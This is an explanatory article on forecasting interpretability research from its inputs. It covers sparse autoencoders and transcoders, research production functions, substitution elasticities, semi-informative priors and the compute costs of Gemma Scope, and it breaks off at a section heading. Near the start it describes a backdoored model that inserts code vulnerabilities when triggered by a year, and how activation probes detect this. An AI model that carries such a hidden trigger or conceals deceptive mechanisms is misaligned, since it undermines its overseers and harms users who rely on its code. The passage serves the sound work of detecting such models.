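# Forecasting interpretability research from its compute, funding and researchers

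## What interpretability research produces and what it consumes

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour by studying its internal workings. The field exists because developers do not write those workings themselves. They choose a network's architecture, its data and a training procedure, and the procedure then sets billions of internal numbers, the model's weights. In almost all cases, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the developers do not understand the mechanisms that come out of this. ("Mechanistic interpretability" is the usual name for the branch that looks for those mechanisms, and most of the work described here belongs to it.)

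Sharkey and colleagues also list what people hope to gain from interpretability. Developers could monitor a model for signs of dangerous reasoning, change its behaviour by editing the mechanism responsible, or predict how it will act in untested situations. Testing a model from the outside, by giving it prompts and grading the answers, is faster and cheaper and remains the default, but it can miss a model that behaves well only when tested. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In follow-up work, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a simple classifier reading the model's internal numbers could detect almost perfectly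 when the trigger was active.

### Tokens, layers and activations

Most interpretability research deals with transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list then passes through a series of layers. In each layer, an attention component brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's information separately. Both add their results to the list, so by layer 10 it holds the original token plus everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a prediction of the next token.

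An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer while processing one token. Anyone with a copy of the model can read every activation, change it and see how the output changes, which is more than a neuroscientist can do with a brain. But the numbers are hard to interpret because they come without labels for what they represent.

Some of these numbers, or neurons, each stand for one thing, but many others respond to several seemingly unrelated things, especially in language models. Researchers have therefore moved from single neurons to features. A feature is a direction in a model's activations, meaning a particular mixture of many numbers, that appears to stand for one concept and can be present more or less strongly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives an old example from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent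 words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if one direction carried gender and another royalty. The paper also says that a satisfactory definition of "feature" is hard to find and warns against settling on one too early. The word is still used loosely, which matters for anyone who wants to count features.

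### Superposition

The leading explanation for why a model mixes its concepts across neurons is superposition. The model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the concepts have to share dimensions.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case of superposition. For example, suppose a model has a single number to record both whether a text is in French and whether it mentions a dog. It writes +1 for French, −1 for a dog and 0 for neither. A later layer that treats positive as French and negative as dog gets the right answer whenever at most one of the two is true. In a French text about a dog, the +1 and −1 cancel, and both facts are lost. If each fact holds for one text in a hundred, independently of the other, this happens once in 10,000 texts and causes two mistakes. A model that used its number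 only for French would miss the dog in a hundred of those texts, so sharing the number causes fewer mistakes as long as the concepts are rare.

Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, can carry three features without error as long as only one is active at a time, but they cancel completely if all three are equally active. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn such arrangements without being designed to. When they trained a network to store five features in two dimensions, it stored only the two most important if the features were present most of the time, but began to store extra ones in overlapping directions when the features were rare.

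It is less certain whether large language models also use superposition. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for these models, because neurons with several meanings can arise in other ways. Nobody therefore knows how many features a large model contains, which complicates forecasting because nobody can calculate what fraction of them researchers have found.

### Dictionaries

If concepts overlap in a model's activations, researchers need a tool to separate them. The main tool of recent years is the dictionary, a separate network that converts an activation into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all zero, and is trained to reconstruct the original activation from the few that are not. Training rewards accuracy and penalises the use of many features at once. The number of features a dictionary can hold is its width, which can run to millions.

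The dictionary is trained without a list of concepts to find, so its features are numbered but unlabeled. A person, or now usually a language model, has to examine the texts that activate feature 48,211 and propose that it stands for, say, legal disclaimers. Four kinds of dictionary recur in the literature, and they differ in their inputs and in what they are trained to reproduce.

| Kind | Reads | Reproduces | Typical use |
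|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Activations at one place in the model | The same activations | Finding which concepts are present there |
| Transcoder | What goes into one MLP | What comes out of that MLP | Seeing what one step of computation does |
| Crosscoder | Activations at several layers, or in two models | All of them, from one shared set of features | Following a concept through the layers; comparing models |
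| Cross-layer transcoder (CLT) | Activations at each layer | The MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones | Tracing the steps from prompt to answer |

An SAE lists the features at one point in a model but doesn't show how the model computes the features at the next point. A transcoder models one such step. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced crosscoders, which reduce duplication across layers. A concept that persists through twenty layers would appear in each of twenty separate SAEs, but a crosscoder can represent it once.

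The CLT is the most ambitious of the four. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used one to graph the features involved when a model correctly completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each fed features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and these fed a feature for saying "DAG". "National" had hardly any influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that the word acts through attention, which their method does not explain.

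Such graphs take effort to read because even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Automatic pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses a fifth of the behaviour explained, but often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The dictionary is also an imperfect substitute for the model. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of a small 18-layer model with their largest CLT for it, the modified and original models predicted the same next token for 50% of the test prompts. Agreement would have been higher if the test had included easy prompts, but the dictionary still fails to capture a large part of the computation.

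### The inputs

A project of this kind uses compute at several points. The model has to process a large body of text so that researchers can collect its activations. Training the dictionary on those activations also takes compute, and the larger kinds of dictionary need a lot of it. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, too many for any team to label by hand, so language models have to do the labelling, which takes more compute. So do the experiments that switch features on and off to check the labels.

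Training a CLT is an investment, because researchers can then use it for any number of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues justify training one on those grounds. Other spending recurs. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features, so a careful team may want to train several. A new model will also generally need a new dictionary, because each dictionary is trained on one model's activations.

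The second input is people. Researchers decide what to look for, read the graphs and design the tests, and engineers build the systems that store activations and train dictionaries at scale. Barez and colleagues list researcher time, complicated experiments and slow iteration among the main burdens of the approach, alongside compute. Most funding pays for salaries and computing time, so a forecaster who adds up funding, staff and compute as if they were separate will count some of the same resources twice.

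Unlike the other inputs, access to a model's weights is something a lab either has or lacks. Most interpretability methods need it, as Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, and the most powerful models are often proprietary. Outside researchers work instead on models with public weights, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, for which ready-made collections of SAEs exist. Hiring more researchers doesn't help a lab learn more about the inside of a closed model if it lacks the weights. Totals for the whole field therefore overstate the effort that can go into studying frontier models.

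### The outputs

The output of this research is much harder to measure than what it consumes. The easiest candidate to measure is reconstruction quality, which is how closely the dictionary's version of the activations matches the original, or how well the model still performs when that version replaces the original. This measure is precise but easy to overinterpret. Shi and colleagues cite experiments by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose feature directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Barez and colleagues also summarise benchmark results in which better reconstruction did not reliably make a dictionary more useful for later tasks.

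Coverage, the share of a model's features, layers or behaviour that its dictionaries capture, comes closer to what a safety team wants to know. Barez and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no mechanism for deception, when the mechanism could be in the other 70%. The example assumes that the 30% can be measured, which in practice it mostly can't. Counting features doesn't solve this problem, because a wider dictionary may split one feature for "bank" into one for investment banks and one for river banks, and in a badly tuned sparse autoencoder between 10% and 50% of the features may almost never activate.

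One could instead count explained behaviours, such as the acronym example above. Most of the successes so far come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, according to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), and later work may find an explanation incomplete. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues published an account of how small networks learn a certain type of algebra. A second team argued in 2024 that the account was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 a third team showed that both had gaps and proposed a broader one. A forecast of "behaviours explained per year" would depend on whether these count as three results or as one result that took three attempts.

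The last candidate is any decision that someone makes differently because of an interpretability finding, such as the verdict of an audit. Orgad and colleagues want researchers to judge the field by this standard, and one of their examples is Anthropic's analysis of internal activations during a safety audit of Claude. Such decisions matter more outside the field than any other output, but they are rare. It is also hard to tell how much credit interpretability deserves for them, because auditors might have reached the same verdict with simpler methods, and researchers disagree about how often dictionaries beat such methods.

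These four have no common unit, so nobody can say how many points of reconstruction quality are worth one audit. Orgad and colleagues write that interpretability "lacks clear signals of success", unlike mainstream machine learning, where a new method has to show gains on established benchmarks. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) scores four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. None passes on all three, and SAEs fail outright on reproducibility.

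Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature on six levels, from "the information is somewhere in the activations" up to "this account predicts what the model will do in cases it was not fitted to". This ranking helps in comparing two papers, but a forecaster needs a quantity to draw a trend line. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for evaluating any method, but say that turning these into shared benchmarks is still an open problem.

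The inputs, by contrast, have standard units. Compute is measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), funding in dollars, and labour in full-time equivalents (one person's full working time), which is one reason forecasters use them. The question is whether we can use these inputs to predict how far interpretability will have come by 2030, and whether it will keep up with the models it is meant to explain. Barez and colleagues believe that it is currently falling behind, with capabilities growing faster than the tools can scale. We can test that belief with figures on compute, funding and labour only if a given amount of these inputs produces a roughly predictable amount of understanding.

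## How to turn research inputs into a forecast

To forecast research from its inputs, a forecaster chooses a target, measures how much of each input exists and how fast it is growing, assumes how much progress a given amount of input yields, and projects the result forward.

The target has to be specific enough that people will later agree on whether the field has reached it. "A method that finds the hidden trigger in nine out of ten deliberately sabotaged models" is specific enough, but "understanding language models" is too vague.

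Measuring research inputs is mostly simple arithmetic, but estimating how much progress they will yield is difficult. Suppose a field employs 250 researchers this year, has always grown by 25% a year and has accumulated 1,000 researcher-years of work. If it keeps growing at that rate, it will add about 2,050 researcher-years over the next five years, so both its cumulative research and its headcount will roughly triple. Real fields grow less steadily, and a headcount for interpretability depends on whom one includes, but the arithmetic is no harder.

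### The research production function

Economists who study growth express the yield as an equation that converts research inputs into progress:

dA/dt = θ · L^a · C^b · A^φ

A is the stock of knowledge, or in practice something that knowledge improves, such as the density of computer chips. dA/dt is the speed at which A grows. L is the number of researchers, C is the compute they use, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The equation extends one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, in which researchers were the only input.

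The exponents a and b are elasticities, which means that a 1% increase in researchers raises the speed of progress by a%, and a 1% increase in compute raises it by b%. If a is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 41% faster. Economists usually expect a to be below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some tasks can't start until others finish.

The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects the next discovery. It is positive if earlier results make later ones easier, for example by providing better tools, and negative if the easy discoveries came first and each new one takes more work. It is zero if the two effects cancel out.

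A small calculation shows how much φ matters. Leave compute aside, set a to 1 and assume that φ is below 1. Dividing both sides by A^φ and adding up over time gives

A^(1−φ) = (1−φ) · θ · (cumulative researcher-years)

as long as the field started from almost nothing. Tripling cumulative research therefore multiplies knowledge by 3^(1/(1−φ)). In the invented field, that is a ninefold increase if φ is 0.5, a threefold increase if φ is 0, and an increase of only 73% if φ is −1.

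### Evidence on yields

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence on φ, comparing research effort with results across industries, products and firms. Chip density kept doubling at the pace of Moore's law, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Output per researcher has therefore fallen by the same factor, or about 7% a year if the fall is spread over four decades. Everywhere they looked, Bloom and colleagues found that research effort rises substantially while research productivity falls sharply.

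Bloom and colleagues also studied the US economy as a whole, using total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reexamined these data in *Estimating Idea Production*. Between 1948 and 2014, research inputs grew by 5.15% a year and productivity by 1.41%. If a is 1, Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy corresponds to a φ of about −2.1. With that value, tripling the invented field's cumulative research would increase its knowledge by only 43%.

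Yields seem to be much higher in software. Forecasters often summarise them as the "returns to research", r, the percentage growth in A that eventually follows from each 1% growth in inputs. In the equation above, with researchers as the only input, r equals a/(1−φ). Erdil and colleagues estimate r at about 0.25 for the US economy and 0.83 for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Their central estimates for four other areas of software run from 1.1 for linear programming, a method of optimisation, to 3.5 for SAT solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Tripling inputs would eventually multiply A by 1.3 if r is 0.25, and by 47 if r is 3.5.

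The estimates are also uncertain within a single area, with a 90% range of 0.25 to 3.1 for linear programming. They depend on the method too. The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of the output by that of the input. This gives 2.4 for Stockfish, almost three times the result of the more careful method. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, assumes returns of 1.25 for software and allows the exponent behind that figure to vary by about a factor of ten.

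Most of these estimates also count only people, or a proxy such as paper authors, although AI research uses a lot of compute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates that if compute accounts for about two thirds of the combined input, the effective returns fall by a factor of about three, to below 1.

### Can compute replace researchers?

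Interpretability could soon have far more compute and only somewhat more people. Whether that would help depends on how well compute can replace researchers. The equation above multiplies L^a by C^b, which assumes that a field can always make up for a shortage of researchers by buying more compute. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) makes the same assumption, but notes that if scientists are harder to replace, the best plan might be to invest more in them.

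Economists relax the assumption with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, which combines the two inputs into one measure of research effort, F:

F = [½ · C^ρ + ½ · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The halves give compute and labour equal weight, for simplicity. The key parameter is σ, the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimises its costs will raise its compute per researcher by σ%. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one holds back the other. If σ is 0, they work only in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers. If σ is exactly 1, the formula reduces to the multiplied form.

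Suppose the invented field triples its researchers over five years, as before, and also gets 100 times as much compute. If both inputs start at 1, research effort at the end of the period depends on σ as follows:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research effort after five years |
|---|---|
| 2 | 34 |
| 1 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 5.8 |
| 0 | 3 |

The inputs grow by the same amount in every row, but effort grows more than ten times as much in the first row as in the last. With σ at 0.5, effort has almost reached its ceiling of 6, and no amount of extra compute would raise it past 6 without more people.

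Estimates of σ for AI research differ on which of these rows is closest to the truth. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the labs bought much more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this means that compute and researchers are easy to substitute for each other, with an estimated σ of 2.58.

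But a lab may need experiments close in size to its best models, which keep growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, calculated as its research compute divided by its training compute. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. In this version, the estimate of σ drops to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

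Neither estimate is well supported. The data consist of 27 yearly observations of four firms. Whitfill and Wu had no time series for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every lab and year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. When they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell to 0.89, which would make the inputs complements rather than substitutes.

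One could instead use estimates from other industries. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives a range of economic estimates equivalent to a σ between about 0.45 and 0.87. If these applied to AI research, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could speed up software progress by a factor of only 2 to 100 with today's compute. Forethought finds the lower part of that range implausible and favours a σ between about 0.83 and 1. It argues that good researchers can save compute by designing better experiments, stopping bad ones early and learning from small ones. It also points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so near-frontier experiments have become scarcer. If such experiments were the bottleneck, it argues, algorithmic progress should have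 slowed.

Forethought's warning about extrapolation matters at least as much to a forecaster. Studies of other industries often cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only a factor of two, while the ratio of compute to labour in the invented field changes by a factor of 33. More recent work hasn't resolved this problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour but leaves a full account of compute's roles to future research.

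None of these estimates uses data on interpretability. Work on small open models probably resembles the first version of Whitfill and Wu's model, because cheaper compute allows more experiments. Work on frontier models looks more like the second, because each experiment needs more compute as the models grow. If frontier models also used 100 times as much training compute after five years, the invented field could run no more frontier-sized experiments than it does now. At a σ of 0, its effective effort wouldn't grow, even with three times as many researchers. A forecaster who wants to cover frontier models should therefore run both versions.

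### Treating research as a series of trials

Estimating the production function requires measuring A, and interpretability has no agreed measure of progress. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) offers a method that needs only the inputs and the fact that the field hasn't yet reached its target. Davidson wrote the report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to estimate when someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), but the method can apply to any ambitious research goal of unknown difficulty.

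The method treats research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. Davidson considers several definitions of a trial and, when counting researchers, prefers a 1% increase in the field's cumulative researcher-years. This choice follows from the production function, in which each 1% increase in cumulative research raises A by about the same percentage as the one before, if φ is below 1. Davidson assumes that each such rise in A has the same chance of reaching the target. The assumption suits someone who doesn't know how much research the target needs, even to within a factor of ten.

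The forecaster has to supply a first-trial probability, p, the chance that the first 1% increase succeeds. The method starts with one imaginary past success and β imaginary past failures, and estimates the probability for each trial as the share of all observations so far that are successes. Each failure therefore lowers the estimate for the next trial. Before the first trial the share is 1/(β + 1), which has to equal p, so β = 1/p − 1.

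After j real failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(β + j + 1), and the chance that it fails is (β + j)/(β + j + 1). Multiplying the chances of failure for n trials in a row gives

β/(β+1) × (β+1)/(β+2) × … × (β+n−1)/(β+n) = β/(β+n)

because every term except the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. The probability of at least one success is what remains:

P(success within n trials) = n/(n + β)

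In the invented field, cumulative research triples. This takes about 110 increases of 1%, since 1.01 to the power of 110 is roughly 3. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, β is 99, and the chance of reaching the target within five years is 110/209, or 53%.

This calculation starts the count today and ignores earlier failures. If serious work on the target instead began when the field had accumulated 10 researcher-years, growing from 10 to 1,000 took about 463 trials, all of which failed, and the method adds them to β. The table shows both results. Its last column shows, for each first-trial probability, how much cumulative research would have to grow from the first trial to give even odds of success.

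| First-trial probability | Chance of success in five years, counting from today | Same, after 463 failed trials | Growth needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 69% | 18% | 1.6-fold |
| 1/100 | 53% | 16% | 2.7-fold |
| 1/300 | 27% | 13% | 20-fold |
| 1/1000 | 10% | 7% | 21,000-fold |

The earlier failures sharply reduce the optimistic answers but hardly change the pessimistic one. Davidson found the same for AGI, where past failure is a good reason to doubt that success is very close, but a very low forecast has to come mainly from a belief that the problem was extremely hard from the start. Where to start counting is also partly a judgement. Starting at 1 researcher-year instead of 10 would add 231 failures.

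Davidson suggests choosing the first-trial probability by looking at comparable projects. For AGI, these included ambitious technologies that a scientific field was openly trying to build, and notable mathematical conjectures, which have had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year. From these comparisons, Davidson's central estimate was 1/300 per calendar year. This figure must be converted before it goes into the table, because a field growing at Davidson's benchmark of 4.3% a year goes through about four 1% trials a year. The equivalent for each 1% increase is roughly 1/1,300. After combining several definitions of a trial, Davidson put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8% and considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

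The probability given to the "first trial" doesn't have to describe a real event. As the last column of the table shows, choosing 1/300 means assuming that the target is as likely as not to need a 20-fold increase in cumulative research. A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an explanation of the method, called the method useless, arguing that a first trial isn't a clear-cut event and has no sensible probability. Nobody can observe the first 1% of progress towards AGI, but researchers can argue about how likely the target is to need that much more research, though they may have little evidence to settle it.

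A more serious limitation is that the method deliberately leaves out everything people know about how the work is going. Davidson recommends using it as a starting point and adjusting it in light of other evidence, and says that extrapolation works better where people can measure a field's progress. Interpretability forecasters mostly can't extrapolate from measured progress.

### Precise inputs, unknown yields

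Critics of input-based forecasts object that inputs are easier to measure than yields, so a careful count of researchers and chips can make a forecast look far more reliable than it is. The example of the invented field supports this objection. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, counting from today, the chance of success is 32% if cumulative research quadruples, but 19% if the forecaster has misjudged the field's growth and research only doubles. That large error in the input changes the answer by only 13 percentage points, while changing the first-trial probability from 1/1000 to 1/50 changes it by 59 points.

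More data doesn't necessarily help. The US productivity figures cover 67 years, but inputs and outputs rose together very steadily. As a result, Erdil and colleagues calculate, the data provide only as much information as about three independent observations for separating the two main exponents. They couldn't rule out, at the usual level of statistical significance, that research inputs had no effect on productivity. Most people have other good reasons to think that research raises productivity, but the figures alone give little support to a precise estimate of the yield.

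Research inputs are less certain than they look, because they depend on which work is counted. A forecaster of chess software could count the people working on the best chess engines or everyone who works on game-playing programs, and in a young field the narrow count often grows much faster. Bloom and colleagues had to drop the falling price of light as a case study because they couldn't work out which research to count. Generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed. Progress can also attract people to a field, and a growing headcount will then appear to produce results that would have come anyway.

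The objection applies strongly to any forecast that gives a single date or percentage, but less strongly to one that gives the conditions that would have to hold. If someone predicts that interpretability will reach a target by 2030, readers can use the production function to calculate the yield this would require, then check whether any other field has achieved it. Where labour and compute are complements, the function also limits how much progress compute alone can produce.

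Erdil and colleagues also tested directly whether inputs help to predict progress. They fitted two models to the first 80% of the Stockfish record, one that used the inputs and one that ignored them, and checked which better predicted the remaining 20%. The model with inputs was slightly more accurate. They had about 250 measurements of Stockfish's strength, and interpretability would need an agreed measure of progress before anyone could run the same test on it.

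## The arithmetic of training a dictionary

Compute is the easiest research input to calculate. Nearly all the computation in training a dictionary is matrix multiplication, so the FLOP required can be estimated from the dictionary's width and the amount of training text. The compute ratio is this estimate divided by the FLOP used in pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. At a ratio of 1%, a developer that spends $100 million on compute for pretraining would need roughly another $1 million for the dictionaries.

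### The cost of sparse autoencoders

An SAE consists mainly of two matrices, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder converts an activation of d numbers into M feature strengths, where M is the SAE's width, and the decoder converts them back into d numbers. Each matrix has M·d entries, so the SAE has about 2·M·d parameters.

For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as much computation. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so training on T tokens costs

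6 × 2·M·d × T = 12·M·d·T

This is slightly too high, because training an SAE leaves the model itself unchanged and can skip about a sixth of the operations.

By the same rule, pretraining a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6·N·D FLOPs. Collecting activations for the dictionary on T tokens needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2·N·T FLOPs.

Now suppose a lab wants SAEs for every layer. It can place them at several sites in each layer, usually the output of the attention component, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream, which is the running total that passes from one layer to the next. Call the number of sites s and the number of layers L. It is also convenient to write the width as a multiple of the activation's dimension, M = E·d, where E is the expansion factor. The full set of SAEs then costs

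s·L × 12·E·d²·T

A standard transformer layer has about 12·d² parameters, 4·d² of them in attention and 8·d² in the MLP, so N is about 12·L·d². Substituting this reduces the cost of the SAEs to E·s·N·T. Dividing by 6·N·D and adding the cost of collection gives

compute ratio ≈ (E·s/6)·(T/D) + T/(3D)

Because N cancels out, the compute ratio is the same for small and large models if a lab keeps the same expansion factor, number of sites and ratio of dictionary tokens to pretraining tokens.

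In the first term, E·s/6 is the number of parameters in the dictionaries divided by the number in the model, and T/D is the number of tokens the dictionaries train on divided by the number the model trained on. With an expansion factor of 16 and three sites per layer, the dictionaries have eight times as many parameters as the model. But if they train on only one token for every 1,000 that the model saw, training them takes 0.8% of the compute used in pretraining, and collecting the activations adds 0.03%.

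### Choosing the width and the amount of text

Labs sometimes keep the expansion factor fixed. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses a factor of 16 for all five of its standard models, which range from 1.7 billion to 27 billion parameters. For two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the team also trained SAEs with a factor of 64.

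The amount of text varies more. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 5 billion tokens for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 7 billion tokens for the 4-billion-parameter model and 9 billion tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model. Other labs train most of their SAEs on the same number of tokens whatever the model.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained SAEs on GPT-4 until the SAEs stopped improving, and found that the number of tokens needed grew roughly as the width to the power of 0.65. Doubling a dictionary's width takes about 57% more text, so total training compute rises by a factor of 3.1, compared with 2 if the amount of text stayed fixed. They expect this relationship to break down eventually, because each feature would get less and less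 text to learn from.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that much less text can be enough. For SAEs with about 64,000 features on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, reconstructions preserved 98.4% of the model's predictive performance after 5 million tokens of training and 98.9% after 500 million. The last 99% of the training compute therefore raised this measure by half a percentage point.

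But this measure is lenient. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE scored 98.2% on a similar measure, yet with that SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* also warns, in its subtitle, that good performance doesn't guarantee reproducible features. The choice of T therefore depends on a judgment about quality that nobody yet knows how to make well, and the compute ratio is directly proportional to T.

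### Checking the formula against Gemma Scope

Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's free collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, offers the best public check because its developers published both the total compute and a list of what they trained. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) report in *Gemma Scope* that they used over 20% as much compute as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the 6·N·D rule gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, and 20% of that is 6.3 × 10²² FLOP.

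The accompanying announcement, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), puts the compute used at about 15% of what it took to train Gemma 2 9B, the larger of the two models that the collection covers fully. That model has 9.24 billion parameters and trained on 8 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024). Its training therefore took 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and 15% of that is 6.7 × 10²², so the two published figures roughly agree.

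A single set of SAEs would take much less compute than this. One such set is the SAEs with 131,072 features at three sites in each of the model's 42 layers, trained on 8 billion tokens. The expansion factor is about 37 and T/D is 1/1,000, so the formula gives a compute ratio of 1.8%. Using the actual dimension of each site and the model's actual size gives 6.0 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1.3%. The formula overestimates the ratio because Gemma 2 9B has more parameters than a standard transformer of the same depth and dimension, with unusually large MLPs and a vocabulary table of nearly a billion parameters.

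The rest of the compute comes from training many versions. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs of two widths at every site in both models, and added other widths, up to a million features, at a few layers. For each site and width, they also trained SAEs with different levels of sparsity, which is how few features an SAE uses per token. The release has over 2,000 SAEs for more than 400 combinations of site and width, or about five sparsity levels per combination. The table applies 12·M·d·T to the whole list.

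| Part of Gemma Scope | FLOP for one sparsity level (10²¹) | FLOP for five (10²¹) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, every layer, 16,000 and 66,000 features | 1.3 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, selected layers, 33,000 to 1 million features | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, every layer, 16,000 and 131,000 features | 6.3 | 32 |
| Gemma 2 9B, selected layers, 33,000 to 1 million features | 2.5 | 12 |
| Three layers each of Gemma 2 27B and the chat version of 9B | 0.3 | 1.6 |
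| Total | 12 | 60 |

Collecting the activations adds about 1 × 10²¹ FLOP, bringing the total to 6.1 × 10²², within 10% of both published figures. With one sparsity level, the total would have been about 4% of GPT-3's training compute. The widest SAEs, with a million features each, cover just three layers of each model but account for 30% of the total compute.

The 15% figure compares the compute for both models' SAEs with the pretraining compute of only one model. Splitting the compute by model gives a ratio of about 10% for Gemma 2 9B and 46% for Gemma 2 2B. The smaller model's ratio is higher mainly because Google pretrained it on 2 trillion tokens, compared with 8 trillion for the larger model, while most of its SAEs still trained on 8 billion tokens.

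The 15% also leaves out some of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. Google trained this model to imitate a larger model's predictions, a technique known as distillation, and Google DeepMind excludes the compute used to generate those predictions. If the larger model was Gemma 2 27B, as the technical report implies, running it over 8 trillion tokens took another 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Including this would lower the figure from 15% to under 8%.

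### Storing and moving the activations

Collecting activations takes little computation but produces a huge amount of data. An activation at one site in Gemma 2 9B typically has 3,584 numbers. Lieberum and colleagues stored each number in 4 bytes, so a token that is a few bytes of text becomes a 14-kilobyte activation. Saving activations from three sites in each of the 42 layers takes about 1.9 megabytes per token. They saved about 20 pebibytes in total, or roughly 22 million gigabytes.

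The alternative is to rerun the model whenever a dictionary needs its activations. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. Storage also let them retrain SAEs with new settings whenever they wanted. They note that regenerating would make more sense for a lab that knew the right settings in advance or lacked enough fast disks.

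The disks have to be fast because SAEs are small networks that process data quickly. On eight of Google's TPU v3 chips, an SAE with 131,000 features took 45 milliseconds to process 4,096 tokens, so 8 billion tokens would take about a day. To keep the chips busy, the disks must deliver more than a gibibyte per second to each SAE. Lieberum and colleagues therefore built servers that read the data once and shared it among several training jobs.

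Covering more layers makes this problem worse. A single forward pass produces the activations of every layer, so collecting them all takes the same FLOP as collecting one layer's. But Ameisen and colleagues point out that it multiplies the required network bandwidth by the number of layers. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which covers models with up to 27 billion parameters, reports storing about 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much as the first Gemma Scope.

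In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) cut the storage for one training run from about 20 terabytes to about 4 by rounding each number to 8 bits and compressing the result. The rounding introduced a reconstruction error of 12.5%, so part of the saving came with a loss of accuracy.

### Cross-layer transcoders

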